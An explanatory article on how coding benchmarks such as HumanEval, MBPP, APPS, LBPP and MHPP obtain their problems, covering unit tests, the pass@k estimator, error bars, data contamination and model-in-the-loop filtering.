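# Where coding benchmarks get their problems: written by hand, or collected from courses and practice sites

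## What a coding benchmark contains and how it is scored

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. If the text includes programs, the model learns to write programs too. For each problem, the model receives a description and writes code to solve it. A script then runs the code on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. The score is the share of problems the model gets right.

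Some teams write new problems for their benchmarks, while others collect existing exercises written for people, such as contest puzzles, drills from practice websites or homework from introductory programming courses. This choice, called the benchmark's sourcing, affects how hard the problems are and whether a model has already been trained on the answers, among other things. Whatever their source, the finished problems have similar parts, and most groups score them in similar ways.

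### The parts of a problem

HumanEval is a convenient specimen. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced it together with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. It holds 164 problems in the programming language Python. One of the easiest begins like this, if we leave out two worked examples:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
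```

The first line is the function signature. It gives the function's name and what goes into it, here a single list. The text in triple quotes is the docstring, which in ordinary Python code explains a function to other programmers and here serves as the problem statement. The first of the two worked examples shows that [1, 2, 3] should become [2, 3, 4]. Signature and docstring together form the prompt, which is all the model sees, and the model has to write the rest of the function. Codex managed this one on about nine attempts in ten, with a single line:

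```python
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

Two further parts stay out of the model's sight. One is the reference solution, a correct program that comes with the problem. The other is a set of unit tests, small checks that each call the function on one input and compare the result with the expected one:

```python
assert incr_list([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]
```

HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, written as Python `assert` statements, which stop the program with an error if the comparison is false. The tests can include cases that are not among the examples in the docstring. For instance, the first problem in OpenAI's published set is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and its first test uses a list that is not in the prompt.

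*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) describes MBPP, or Mostly Basic Programming Problems. A typical MBPP prompt is a one-sentence description followed by three `assert` lines. These lines are the tests, so the model sees every test its answer must pass. They also replace the function signature by showing the function's name and the order of its inputs.

### One function, or a whole program

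Both of those benchmarks have the model write a single function. Many problems from contest sites instead require a complete program that reads its input and prints its output as text. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from coding websites and included both kinds, which they labeled "call-based" and "standard input".

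The list exercise above happens to exist in both. On SPOJ, a site with programming exercises and automatic marking, Mostafa 36a2 (2022), in *Python junior testing his keyboard*, set the task of reading a line of up to 1,000 numbers and printing each one increased by 1. A short Python answer would be:

```python
for x in input().split():
    print(int(x) + 1)
```

The arithmetic is the same as before, but the program must now read a line of text, split it at the spaces, convert each piece to a number and print the results in an accepted layout. A beginner can have the right idea and still get the input or output wrong, and the exercise itself is about a junior programmer who keeps getting errors from Python's input function. Models can fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues noted that most APPS test problems call for whole programs, unlike most of the code Codex was trained on, and they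 added one sample input and output to each prompt as a formatting hint. Codex still solved only 4.1% of the introductory APPS problems on a first attempt, compared with 28.8% of HumanEval problems. The format can't explain the whole gap, since APPS statements are also long (293 words on average) and the problems differ in other ways.

In the whole-program format, the tests are plain text, so they work for any programming language. The SPOJ exercise accepts answers in Bash as well as Python. It also accepts numbers on one line or on separate lines, so a checker that compared the output character by character would reject some correct programs. Problems whose right answers differ in more than layout are harder to check, and some benchmark makers drop them, as Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) did when they collected problems from contest sites for *LiveCodeBench*.

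### Why the answer has to run

For years, most researchers scored generated code by comparing its text with the reference solution, which takes less computation than running the program. The usual measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts how many short runs of words two texts share. It works badly for code. A correct answer to the list problem could use a loop that builds a new list item by item, and it would share little text with the one-line version. Changing the plus sign in the one-line version to a minus leaves the text nearly identical but makes the program wrong. Austin and colleagues point out that renaming the variables alone lowers the overlap.

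In two studies, BLEU scores were a poor guide to whether code worked. On the interview-level problems collected by Hendrycks and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 model they tested got a BLEU score of 29.7 and solved 0.33% of the problems, while the much larger GPT-Neo got 29.1 and solved 0.57%. GPT-Neo's BLEU score also rose as the problems got harder, even as its success rate fell. Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for right and wrong Codex answers to four HumanEval problems, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

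Benchmark makers run the code a model writes, but first they have to isolate it, because models tend to keep writing past the end of the answer or surround it with commentary. Chen and colleagues stopped Codex when it began a new function or one of a few other kinds of statement. Raihan, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *CSEPrompts*, a benchmark of introductory exercises, deleted the explanations from eight models' replies by hand and then tested the remaining code with pytest, a standard Python testing tool.

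Running untrusted code is also risky, whether a person or a model wrote it. Chen and colleagues used a sandbox, an environment from which a program cannot reach the host machine or most of the network. In the public *human eval* code, the developers disabled the line that executes the answers so that users have to read a warning before they enable it.

An answer normally counts only if it passes every test. For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the average share of tests passed, because models in 2021 solved so few problems. GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of the problems. Chen and colleagues ignored the average when they ran Codex on APPS. That seems right, because code that passes only some tests may be a sign of progress but isn't ready to use.

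### From test results to pass@k

Given the same prompt twice, a model may write a correct program the first time and a broken one the second. *Dr. Boot* (2025) traces the usual way of handling this to Kulal and colleagues, who in 2019 had a model write k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. The result is called pass@k. With only one batch of k programs per problem, the figure is noisy. Chen and colleagues kept the quantity and changed the way of estimating it. They draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c samples that pass all the tests, and compute for each problem

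pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average of this value over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked at random from the n without putting any back, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. If fewer than k samples failed, the value is 1.

If 3 of 10 samples for a problem pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, the plain success rate. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

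A simpler calculation takes 0.7 as the probability that one attempt fails. Five attempts then all fail with probability 0.7^5, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. This would be exactly right if the model's true success rate were 0.30, but 3 out of 10 is only an estimate of that rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.30 and a lab repeats the ten-sample experiment many times, with the number of passes varying each time. The simple formula then averages about 0.760, well short of the true 0.832, while the formula with the two C terms averages 0.832. The simple formula averages too low because (1 − p)^k is a curved function of p, so guessing p too low lowers the score more than guessing it too high by the same amount raises it.

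Chen and colleagues prove the general case. The number of passes c follows a binomial distribution with success rate p, so the expected value of the fraction is the sum of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Because C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) equals C(n, k) × C(n − k, i), the sum reduces to (1 − p)^k, the probability that all k samples fail. They also found that the simple formula's shortfall doesn't fully disappear even when n is more than five times k, so a lab that used that formula could raise its reported score just by drawing more samples.

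The better formula still gives unstable estimates when n is small. In the example, two passes instead of three would have given a pass@5 of 0.778, and four would have given 0.976. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends an n of at least two to four times k; Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for values of k up to 100. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) confirms that their formula is still the standard one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to a misuse of it, in which people set n to the number of tests instead of the number of independent attempts at the same problem.

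Readers of benchmark tables should check which k a score uses. Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt works, while pass@100 measures how often at least one of a hundred does, which matches a user's experience only if they have a perfect way to pick out a working answer. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval at pass@1 and 77.5% at pass@100. When Chen and colleagues chose one of the hundred samples without running the tests, taking the one the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. The MBPP paper's headline result, 59.6% for its largest model, is the share of problems that at least one of 80 samples solved, so it should not be compared with another model's pass@1. Only around 15% of the individual samples were correct.

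### How much the number of problems matters

Drawing more samples reduces only part of the noise, because the rest comes from the limited number of problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an endless pool of similar questions and estimates how much the score would typically change with a different draw. When each question is simply right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N), where s is the score and N is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

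For a model that scores 90% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is 2.3 points and the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.6 points, or roughly 85% to 95%. Many claimed improvements are smaller than that. Comparing two models problem by problem gives a more precise estimate of the difference, since both tend to fail on the same problems, but a small gap can still be due to chance. In Miller's example, two invented models score 3.1 points apart on HumanEval, and the interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points in favor of the higher-scoring model to 1.0 in favor of the other. Sampling more answers to each problem also has limited value. If the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the benchmark, even unlimited resampling removes at most two-thirds of the variance.

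Miller also warns that a model tends to get questions from the same group right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The same problem probably arises at least sometimes with twenty exercises from the same programming course.

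The endless pool is hypothetical, and its contents depend on where the problems come from. For HumanEval, it would contain the other problems that the same few people at OpenAI might have written. The interval accounts for chance in which problems they thought of, but not for the difference in scores between their problems and a university's homework, which could be much larger than 4.6 points.

### Where problems come from

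Researchers get benchmark problems in four main ways. Experts can write them, as OpenAI's engineers and researchers did for HumanEval, or a larger group of paid crowdworkers can write them to common instructions, as for MBPP. Researchers can also collect problems from practice and contest sites, as Jain and colleagues did for LiveCodeBench, or from programming courses. CSEPrompts uses both kinds of source, with 118 problems from practice sites and 101 from online university courses. The table counts only the course problems, and its last column applies Miller's formula to each set.

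| Route | Example | Problems scored | Tests per problem | 95% interval at a 90% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write | HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 on average | ±4.6 points |
| Crowdworkers write | MBPP | 500 (of 974) | 3 | ±2.6 points |
| Sites supply | LiveCodeBench, May 2024 | 511 | 17 on average | ±2.6 points |
| Courses supply | CSEPrompts, course part | 101 | at least 5 | ±5.9 points |

The line between writing and collecting is not airtight. Austin and colleagues, for instance, allowed their crowdworkers to consult the internet.

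## Problems written for the benchmark: HumanEval, MBPP and later suites

Chen and colleagues trained Codex on Python files gathered in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found more than ten public repositories there with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a contest site that supplied part of APPS. A model trained on GitHub could therefore do well on APPS by reproducing solutions from its training data, and they give this as their reason for writing all 164 HumanEval problems by hand.

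"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", which introduced HumanEval, says in a caption that hand-writing the problems is "not a guarantee for problem novelty" and claims only that they were not copied programmatically. That rules out a script that scrapes a website, but a person could still have typed up a half-remembered exercise. The easiest tasks, such as adding 1 to every number in a list, almost certainly already appear somewhere in the 159 gigabytes of Python used to train Codex, so writing them by hand gives only new wording and perhaps a new function name.

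### Three problems from HumanEval

To show the range of the suite, Chen and colleagues print three problems, each with the probability that a single answer from Codex passes the tests. One is the list exercise from the previous section, at 90%. Another asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is again one line long, but Codex got it right only 17% of the time. The model has to apply one check to the position and another to the number, and the team lists difficulty matching operations to the right variables among the model's weaknesses.

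The prompt for the hardest of the three problems includes a finished function, `encode_cyclic`, which cuts a string into groups of three letters and moves the first letter of each group to the end, so "abc" becomes "bca". The model has to write `decode_cyclic`, which undoes this. Codex succeeded with probability 0.005, or one answer in 200. At that rate, 100 attempts would include a working answer only about 39% of the time. Three such moves return a group to its starting order, so calling `encode_cyclic` twice on the encoded string solves the problem.

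The team picked these examples for display, so they show how much two problems can differ but not how many there are of each kind. Codex solved 28.8% of the whole suite with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. It therefore failed to solve roughly 49 problems even after a hundred attempts, although the same small group of people had written all the problems in the same format.

The range of HumanEval's problems mattered less as models improved. *MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorted the problems by the skill they require. It put 29 problems (17.7%) in a class that needs only elementary string handling or arithmetic and 33 (20.1%) in one that mainly needs familiarity with Python, and the models it studied rarely failed on either. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved about 90% of the suite, which leaves about sixteen problems on which a better model could improve.

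### What Google asked its crowdworkers to do

Austin and colleagues at Google wanted many more problems than a few researchers would write, so they used an internal pool of crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python. For each problem, the crowdworkers filled in three cells of an online notebook with a description, a function that solves the problem, and the tests.

The description had to be clear enough for a person to write the program without asking questions. Workers unsure of their English could paste it into a grammar checker. The function had to return its result without printing anything, import any library it needed and define no global variables. Its name had to be lowercase and, if possible, descriptive. Workers could make it as long as they liked.

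The MBPP team asked workers to write at least three `assert` statements as tests. It told them that covering edge cases would be good but was "not a requirement", which is one reason the tests let some wrong programs through. Workers could use the internet for reference, and they could cooperate as long as their answers were "different enough" from one another's. The instructions did not forbid taking a problem from a website.

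The result was 974 problems. To see what was in them, the team drew 100 at random and gave each one or more tags:

| Tag | Share of the 100 problems |
|---|---|
| Mathematical, such as the volume of a sphere | 58% |
| List processing | 43% |
| String processing | 19% |
| Integer sequences | 9% |
| Other data structures | 2% |

The shares add up to 131% because a problem can have several tags. The collection leans heavily towards arithmetic and lists. The reference solutions have a median length of five lines, a mean of 6.8 and a maximum of 50. Some problems are hard because the solver has to know the definition of a particular number sequence, which has little to do with programming.

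### The edited subset

Austin and colleagues found many flaws when they read through the MBPP problems. Some functions took both a list and its length as inputs, which is unnecessary in Python because a function can get the length from the list itself. Some descriptions were vague or ambiguous, such as "count the number of squares in a rectangle". Other problems had a solution that did something the description didn't mention, such as truncating a decimal number to a whole number before returning it, and tests that required this.

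They then edited or threw out problems by hand until they had 426 they trusted. They removed special conditions, such as having to use a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns). They gave functions ordinary inputs and outputs, replaced success or failure messages with true and false where they could, and allowed a small tolerance when a test compared decimal numbers. If a problem asked for the largest few numbers in a list without giving an order, they added the order to the text or changed the test.

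A hundred problems appear in both the original and edited versions. Editors changed the descriptions of 56, the tests of 30, and at least one of the two in 71. Google's largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited problems. Two smaller models scored 10 and 13 percentage points higher on the edited problems. One table in the paper seems to have its tick marks reversed, which makes the edited problems look harder, but the text and other figures indicate that they were easier.

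Some of the gain on the edited version is due to chance. The largest model solved 16 problems only in the edited version and none only in the original, but about two of those 16 had no edits, and the model had failed in one run and succeeded in the other. That leaves about 14 problems in every hundred where a change to the wording or the tests seems to have turned a failure into a success.

The team also looked at 38 problems where a model's results on the two versions differed. In 15 of them, editors had changed only the description, and in 11 of those 15 they had added detail. For example, one original didn't say that a nested list had to be flattened before summing. A model may fail such a problem even though it can write the intended program, because the description doesn't fully specify it. In two of the 15, though, the editors had dropped a requirement, which may have made the task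 easier, so clearer descriptions may not account for all of the 16 points.

Most of the paper's experiments, including the one behind its headline result of 59.6%, use the unedited problems. Later researchers have often preferred the edited ones. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tests seven models on 257 of the edited problems and all of HumanEval, and acknowledges that both sets are fairly easy by 2025 standards.

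### How much of MBPP came from the web

Dai and colleagues read through MBPP's test problems and recognised many from GeeksforGeeks, a website with programming tutorials and worked exercises. They then ran a leakage detection tool that searches Bing for the text of each question and compares the wording of the results. They counted a problem as contaminated if the similarity went above 0.7, and the tool flagged 65.4% of the test set, or about 327 of 500 problems. They blame this on letting the problem writers use the internet and not removing questions taken directly from websites.

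The errors in MBPP look like the errors of people copying in a hurry. In one problem, the solver must find the perimeter of a cylinder. A cylinder doesn't have an obvious perimeter, and GPT-4 offered a formula with π in it. The tests expect something else:

```python
assert perimeter(2, 4) == 12
assert perimeter(1, 2) == 6
```

For one problem about a cylinder, the reference solution adds the diameter to the height and doubles the result, which gives the length of the cylinder's outline seen from the side. Dai and colleagues think the original question had a formula or picture that was lost. Another problem asks for the "n'th smart number" without defining it. According to the reference code, a smart number has three different prime factors, so the first is 30 (2 × 3 × 5). GPT-4 guessed that the answer was n squared. A third problem asks for the longest subsequence with a certain "difference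 between adjacent elements" but omits the condition, which Dai and colleagues quote from a fuller version, that the difference must be 0 or 1.

The odd function inputs that Austin and colleagues noticed probably have the same origin. In C, a function that receives an array usually needs its length as well, and teaching sites often give solutions in several languages with the same inputs in each.

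Dai and colleagues analysed errors that strong models made on MBPP and attribute 18.82% of them to flaws in the problems. Unclear descriptions account for 10.59% of the errors, and missing conditions or wrong tests for 8.23%.

### Why Google's own check found so little

In 2021 Austin and colleagues looked for overlap between MBPP and their training data and found little. For each problem, they searched for the training document that shared the most lines with the reference solution. They ignored lines that occur more than twice in MBPP, since these are mostly generic ones such as a bare `return`. Only 32 of the 974 solutions (3.3%) had more than half of their lines matched. For 91.5%, the overlap was one or two lines.

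It is tempting to ask which of 3.3% and 65.4% is right, but the two teams measured different things:

- Google's team compared solutions, while the detection tool compares questions. A worker who copied a question and wrote a fresh solution would pass the first check and fail the second. So would a worker who copied both and renamed the variables, because the first check needs lines to match exactly.
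- Google's team searched the training data of its own models, which held 2.97 billion documents but did not deliberately include source code files. The detection tool searches whatever Bing can find.
- By 2024, MBPP had been public for three years. Some of the tool's matches could be copies of MBPP itself, which would say nothing about where the crowdworkers got their problems.

MBPP's descriptions are also short, averaging about 16 words. Two people who independently ask for a function that reverses a string will write nearly the same sentence, so a high similarity score on a text that short is weak evidence of copying.

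So the share of problems that workers copied from the web could be well below 65.4%. But copying probably wasn't rare, because Dai and colleagues recognised some of the problems from GeeksforGeeks, and some were missing pictures or definitions. The 3.3% figure doesn't show how common copying was, since it mostly shows that Google's 2021 models were unlikely to be reciting solutions line by line.

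Crowdworkers were partly collecting problems from websites rather than writing them, and doing it poorly. Condensing a web page into one sentence loses most of the full statement, pictures and input limits that someone collecting problems deliberately could keep.

Expert problem setters borrow too, though more skilfully. *AutoCode* (2025) reports interviews with eight expert setters of contest problems, all of whom said they often start from a specific existing problem and add, remove or change some of its conditions. A good setter ends up with a puzzle that needs a new idea. "Written by hand" covers everything from such puzzles to lightly reworded web pages, so readers of benchmark tables can't tell from the phrase alone which they are getting.

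### LBPP: new problems that a model has to fail

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, introduced Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a set of 161 problems in HumanEval's style with a median of four tests each. Copies of HumanEval had spread widely through GitHub, and the team wanted a replacement that no model had seen.

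All the annotators had competitive programming experience. They could write a problem from scratch or take inspiration from programming textbooks that were not freely available online. They could not copy an exercise from the web or from a language model, and they had to cite whatever had inspired them so that reviewers could compare the two. Reviewers also searched the web for each problem and checked that it was original, hard and unambiguous. About a third of the proposals failed one of these checks. If that share applies to everything the annotators submitted, they wrote roughly 240 proposals to get 161 problems.

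Annotators also had to come up with problems that a strong in-house model could not solve, which affects how to read the scores. This is model-in-the-loop filtering, in which a benchmark maker keeps only the problems that a chosen model fails.

All 28 models that Matton and colleagues compared scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval. GPT-4o fell from 90% to 63%, and Cohere's own Command R+ fell from 65% to 22%. Most models solved less than half of LBPP. The team attributes the drop to LBPP's problems being harder and absent from training data. Among the errors that two of the models shared, 21% involved two- or three-dimensional arrays and 18% involved graphs (networks of linked points).

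### How filtering lowers the score

Part of a drop like this would appear even if the annotators had written ordinary problems. Suppose they write 100 problems, and the filter model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. If the model tries each problem once and the annotators discard every problem it solves, on average 5 easy problems that it happened to miss and 45 hard ones remain. On a second try, the same model should solve 4.5 of the easy problems and 4.5 of the hard ones, or 9 out of 50. Filtering alone has lowered its expected score from 50% to 18%.

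Another model's score on the filtered benchmark depends on how much it resembles the filter model. If it finds the same problems easy and hard, its score will also drop to 18%. If it is equally good overall but its strengths are unrelated to the filter model's, the surviving problems are an ordinary sample for it and its score stays at 50%. Real models fall somewhere in between, because they learn from much the same text and tend to fail on the same problems. So a filtered benchmark understates every model's ability to some extent, especially for models similar to the filter model.

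The LBPP scores may hint at this second effect. Command R+ and Anthropic's Claude 2 both scored 65% on HumanEval, but on LBPP Claude 2 scored 34% and Command R+, made by Cohere, which did the filtering, scored 22%. I wouldn't rely on this example, though, because Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B, which is unrelated to Cohere's models, fell just as far, from 63% to 20%.

Filtering out the problems a model solves also raises the share of faulty ones. No model can solve a problem with a wrong test or a missing definition, so the filter always keeps it. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed problems are faulty and the filter model solves 70% of the sound ones. On average, 28.5 sound problems remain along with all 5 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 15%. The human review of LBPP is important because, without it, a low score could be due to either hard problems or faulty ones.

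The drop from 90% to 63% therefore reflects at least three things that the scores alone can't separate: the filter, the annotators' effort to write harder problems, and the absence of the answers from training data. Rankings are a little more informative, since a filter lowers every model's score. Matton and colleagues found that scores on LBPP and HumanEval correlate strongly, with some exceptions. Mistral Large led on HumanEval with 92% but came fifth on LBPP with 50%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from third to first. Mistral Large may have been overfitted to HumanEval-style problems, or it may only have shared more weaknesses with Cohere's model.

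### MHPP: seven ways to make a problem hard

Dai and colleagues built Mostly Hard Python Problems (MHPP) as a replacement for HumanEval. They studied the mistakes that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model DeepSeek Coder made on HumanEval and sorted the causes into seven types. Twelve annotators, all with a master's or doctoral degree in computer science, then wrote 30 problems for each type. They did not have to make a live model fail each problem. The table gives the rule for each type and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o1-preview, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both models gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token.

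| Type | What the annotators had to write | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | More than 200 words, including irrelevant information | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Redefinition | More than one new concept or rule, with explanations | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Shortcut | A short solution through lateral thinking, mathematics or game theory | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Commonsense | More than one everyday concept, left unexplained | 60.0% | 70.0% |
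| Cornercase | More than one special case to handle | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| Complexity | More than three steps | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Codesense | More than one specific Python package | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| All 210 | | 51.4% | 68.1% |

With repeated sampling, GPT-4o's pass@1 was 51.1%, nearly the same as in the table.

In one of the commonsense problems, two companies stand at opposite ends of a straight road, with two towns between them. Each morning some people from each town walk to the left company and some to the right, all at the same speed, and the program has to count the encounters. Only people walking towards each other can meet, so the answer is the number going right from the left town times the number going left from the right town. With 31 and 13 people, that makes 403. GPT-4 wrote working code but misunderstood the situation, adding a second product for the people who walk away from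 each other.

MHPP's problems are much longer than the older ones, averaging 167.6 words, and have 14 tests on average. Annotators could not copy or paraphrase problems from public websites. Reviewers searched the web for each problem and ran the same detection tool that had flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test set. They excluded six problems, which the annotators replaced with new ones. This is a big improvement, but it is partly due to differences in what was being checked. MHPP's problems had not been published yet, so the tool could not find copies of them, and a 168-word text is far less likely than a 16-word one to resemble another page by accident.

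Dai and colleagues report GPT-4o's score with a margin of ±0.11 points, based on repeating the test ten times on the same 210 problems. Miller's formula, which accounts for the choice of problems, gives about ±6.8 points for the total and ±17.5 points for GPT-4o's 40% on the 30 shortcut problems. The totals are precise enough to show that o1-preview is better, but most differences between problem types are too small to mean much.

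The two teams also disagreed about what to publish. Dai and colleagues kept the tests and reference solutions private, and researchers submit a model's answers to a server that returns only a report. Matton and colleagues released LBPP in full and expect it to leak into training data, as HumanEval and MBPP did. They object to hidden benchmarks because outsiders cannot inspect failures and have to trust that the problems are sound. The flawed cylinder and smart-number problems lend that objection some support.

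### Hand-written suites since 2025

Most of the newer suites rely on scarcer experts. *OIBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 problems from coaches of Chinese university and school programming teams, who had 20 years of coaching experience on average. The problems are at the level of an informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school students. Coaches either wrote new problems or contributed unpublished ones of their own, so the set is partly collected, but from material that web crawlers could not reach. Changing the numbers or rephrasing the statement of an existing problem did not make it original. Six students who had won at least a silver medal in a national contest reviewed the problems. GPT-4o solved 2.65% of them, and o4-mini-high, the strongest model in the mid-2025 comparison, solved 36.35%. The team then published all the problems and their solutions.

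*FrontierCS* (2025) has 156 problems from doctoral researchers and top contest participants. The best possible answer to each is unknown. The model might have to pack shapes into as small a space as it can, and a script scores the result. There is no reference answer to memorise, although many of the problems are variants of existing contest problems.

Another approach is to keep familiar problems and change the programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 problems, including classics such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter of a text along the alphabet. The team assigned difficulty levels by expert judgement before running any model, so the problems were not filtered by model performance. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but the best score was 11.2% in five deliberately awkward languages, including one whose programs consist only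 of spaces, tabs and line breaks. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that cope with such languages by metaprogramming (writing programs that produce or manipulate other programs), so that score is not a fixed limit.

### What a hand-written problem costs

Published figures for the money and time this work takes are rare and rough. Matton and colleagues say that one high-quality example, an instruction paired with code, may cost "upwards of dozens of US dollars". *CoreCodeBench* (2025), which has larger tasks taken from real software projects, reports about one task per annotator per hour. For *UniCode* (2025), experienced contest programmers spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each of 113 generated problems, more than 30 hours in all. Training takes additional time. Annotators for *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark of translation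 between data-science tools, had to pass a quiz, a tutorial and a trial task before they could contribute.

Assuming $50 a problem, a guess within Matton and colleagues' range, a suite of LBPP's size would cost about $8,000, plus the cost of rejected proposals. Ten thousand problems, the size of APPS, would cost $500,000, and writing them at one an hour would take a full-time worker about five years. This is probably why the expert-written suites here have only 156 to 250 problems. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that annotation costs also limit the size of benchmarks in which models write code from pictures.

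To reduce the work of writing problems by hand, some benchmarks have models write them and people check them. For *DevBench* (2026), three models from different companies wrote 684 candidates each. Two reviewers then judged each candidate on criteria including usefulness and realism, and a filter removed 41 of the 2,052 for being too similar to problems in older benchmarks. Model-written problems can still have defects. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), human checkers judged 87.6% of the model-written problems to be correct. The paper reports similar defects in BigCodeBench, which people annotated by hand, so they aren't unique to problems written by models.

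The FrontierCS team has since stopped writing problem statements almost entirely. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take a research paper and its released code, delete the code for the paper's main contribution, and ask an agent to write something better in its place. They made all but one of the 48 tasks this way. An agent passes only if its code beats the original on every measure and every hidden workload. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs.

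## Problems collected from practice and contest sites

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the 10,000 problems in APPS from coding websites between late 2020 and early 2021, then spent six months cleaning them. This avoided the work of writing problems by hand, because other people had already written, tested and repeatedly solved them.

On a contest site such as Codeforces, competitors usually get five to ten new problems and about three hours, and a server runs their programs on hidden tests. Practice sites such as HackerRank and GeeksforGeeks keep a collection of exercises that people work through in their own time. LeetCode runs contests and also keeps a practice collection.

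*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) prints one contest problem in full, Backspace from Codeforces. The solver gets two strings and must decide whether typing the first, with Backspace pressed in place of some letters, can produce the second. For example, typing "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The problem statement also gives the input and output formats, size limits, a two-second time limit and a small example. Codeforces rates the problem's difficulty at 1500 on a scale from 800 to 3500, which means a competitor rated 1500 has an even chance of solving it.

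### Choosing the sites and downloading the pages

The choice of sites largely settles how hard a benchmark will be. It also affects the tests, because sites differ in what they publish:

| Site | What collectors could get | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | Statements, difficulty ratings, all tests | |
| LeetCode | Statements, starter code, difficulty labels, users' solutions, example tests | Hidden tests |
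| Codeforces | Statements, ratings, right and wrong submissions, short tests | The full text of tests longer than about 400 characters |
| GeeksforGeeks, HackerRank | Statements, difficulty labels, solutions, sample tests | Thorough tests for some problems |

Collectors fill the gaps in the last column with tests of their own, often with a language model's help.

For each site, benchmark builders write a scraper, a script that downloads pages and extracts the problem statement, examples and difficulty label. Pages differ from site to site, so a scraper can easily miss a section or extract the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand that the text they collected matched the websites.

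Formulas are the easiest part of a problem to damage. The Backspace page limits the strings to 2·10⁵ characters in total. A script that dropped the superscript would turn this into 2·105, or 210 characters, and almost any method is fast enough on inputs that short. Hendrycks and colleagues kept formulas in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and used a commercial tool to convert formulas that sites show as pictures, so the models had to read LaTeX as well as English.

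### Which problems collectors throw out

Problems that depend on a picture cannot be used if the model reads only text. Jain and colleagues also left out problems with several correct answers. Interactive problems are hard to check too. In these, the program prints a question, a judging program replies, and the next question can depend on the reply, so a fixed list of inputs and outputs cannot test the program.

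These exclusions may remove many problems. Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of their 117 validation problems had several correct answers. They assumed this was the case if, on one test, correct human solutions produced five different outputs, or two outputs that each came from more than one person's program.

The excluded problems also seem to be harder for models than for people. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes both types. Of its problems, 21% are constructive, meaning that the solver has to build an object that meets given conditions, and 4% are interactive. Most models were rated below 1500 on the constructive problems. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2116 overall but only around 1500 on the interactive ones. A benchmark without such problems therefore probably makes models look better than they would in a real contest.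 *InteractBench* (2026), by contrast, consists of contest problems in which some information is hidden from the solver.

Keeping problems with several correct answers also makes marking less accurate. Li and colleagues marked programs against the output that most human solutions gave, which rejects some correct programs. When they accepted any output that a human solution gave, many more wrong programs passed.

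APPS probably also rejects some correct programs. One of the sample problems in the paper is to colour a tree's edges with as few colours as possible, so that edges that meet have different colours. Swapping two colours gives another correct answer, but the test framework compares outputs with stored ones. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that their tests never reject a correct program, because the tests come from sites with many users. However, the sites may use a special checker for such problems, which would not be copied with the tests.

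### Removing duplicates

Popular puzzles appear on several sites, so a benchmark that collects from more than one site can include duplicates. A duplicate gives one problem extra weight in the score. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set, the model has already trained on the answer.

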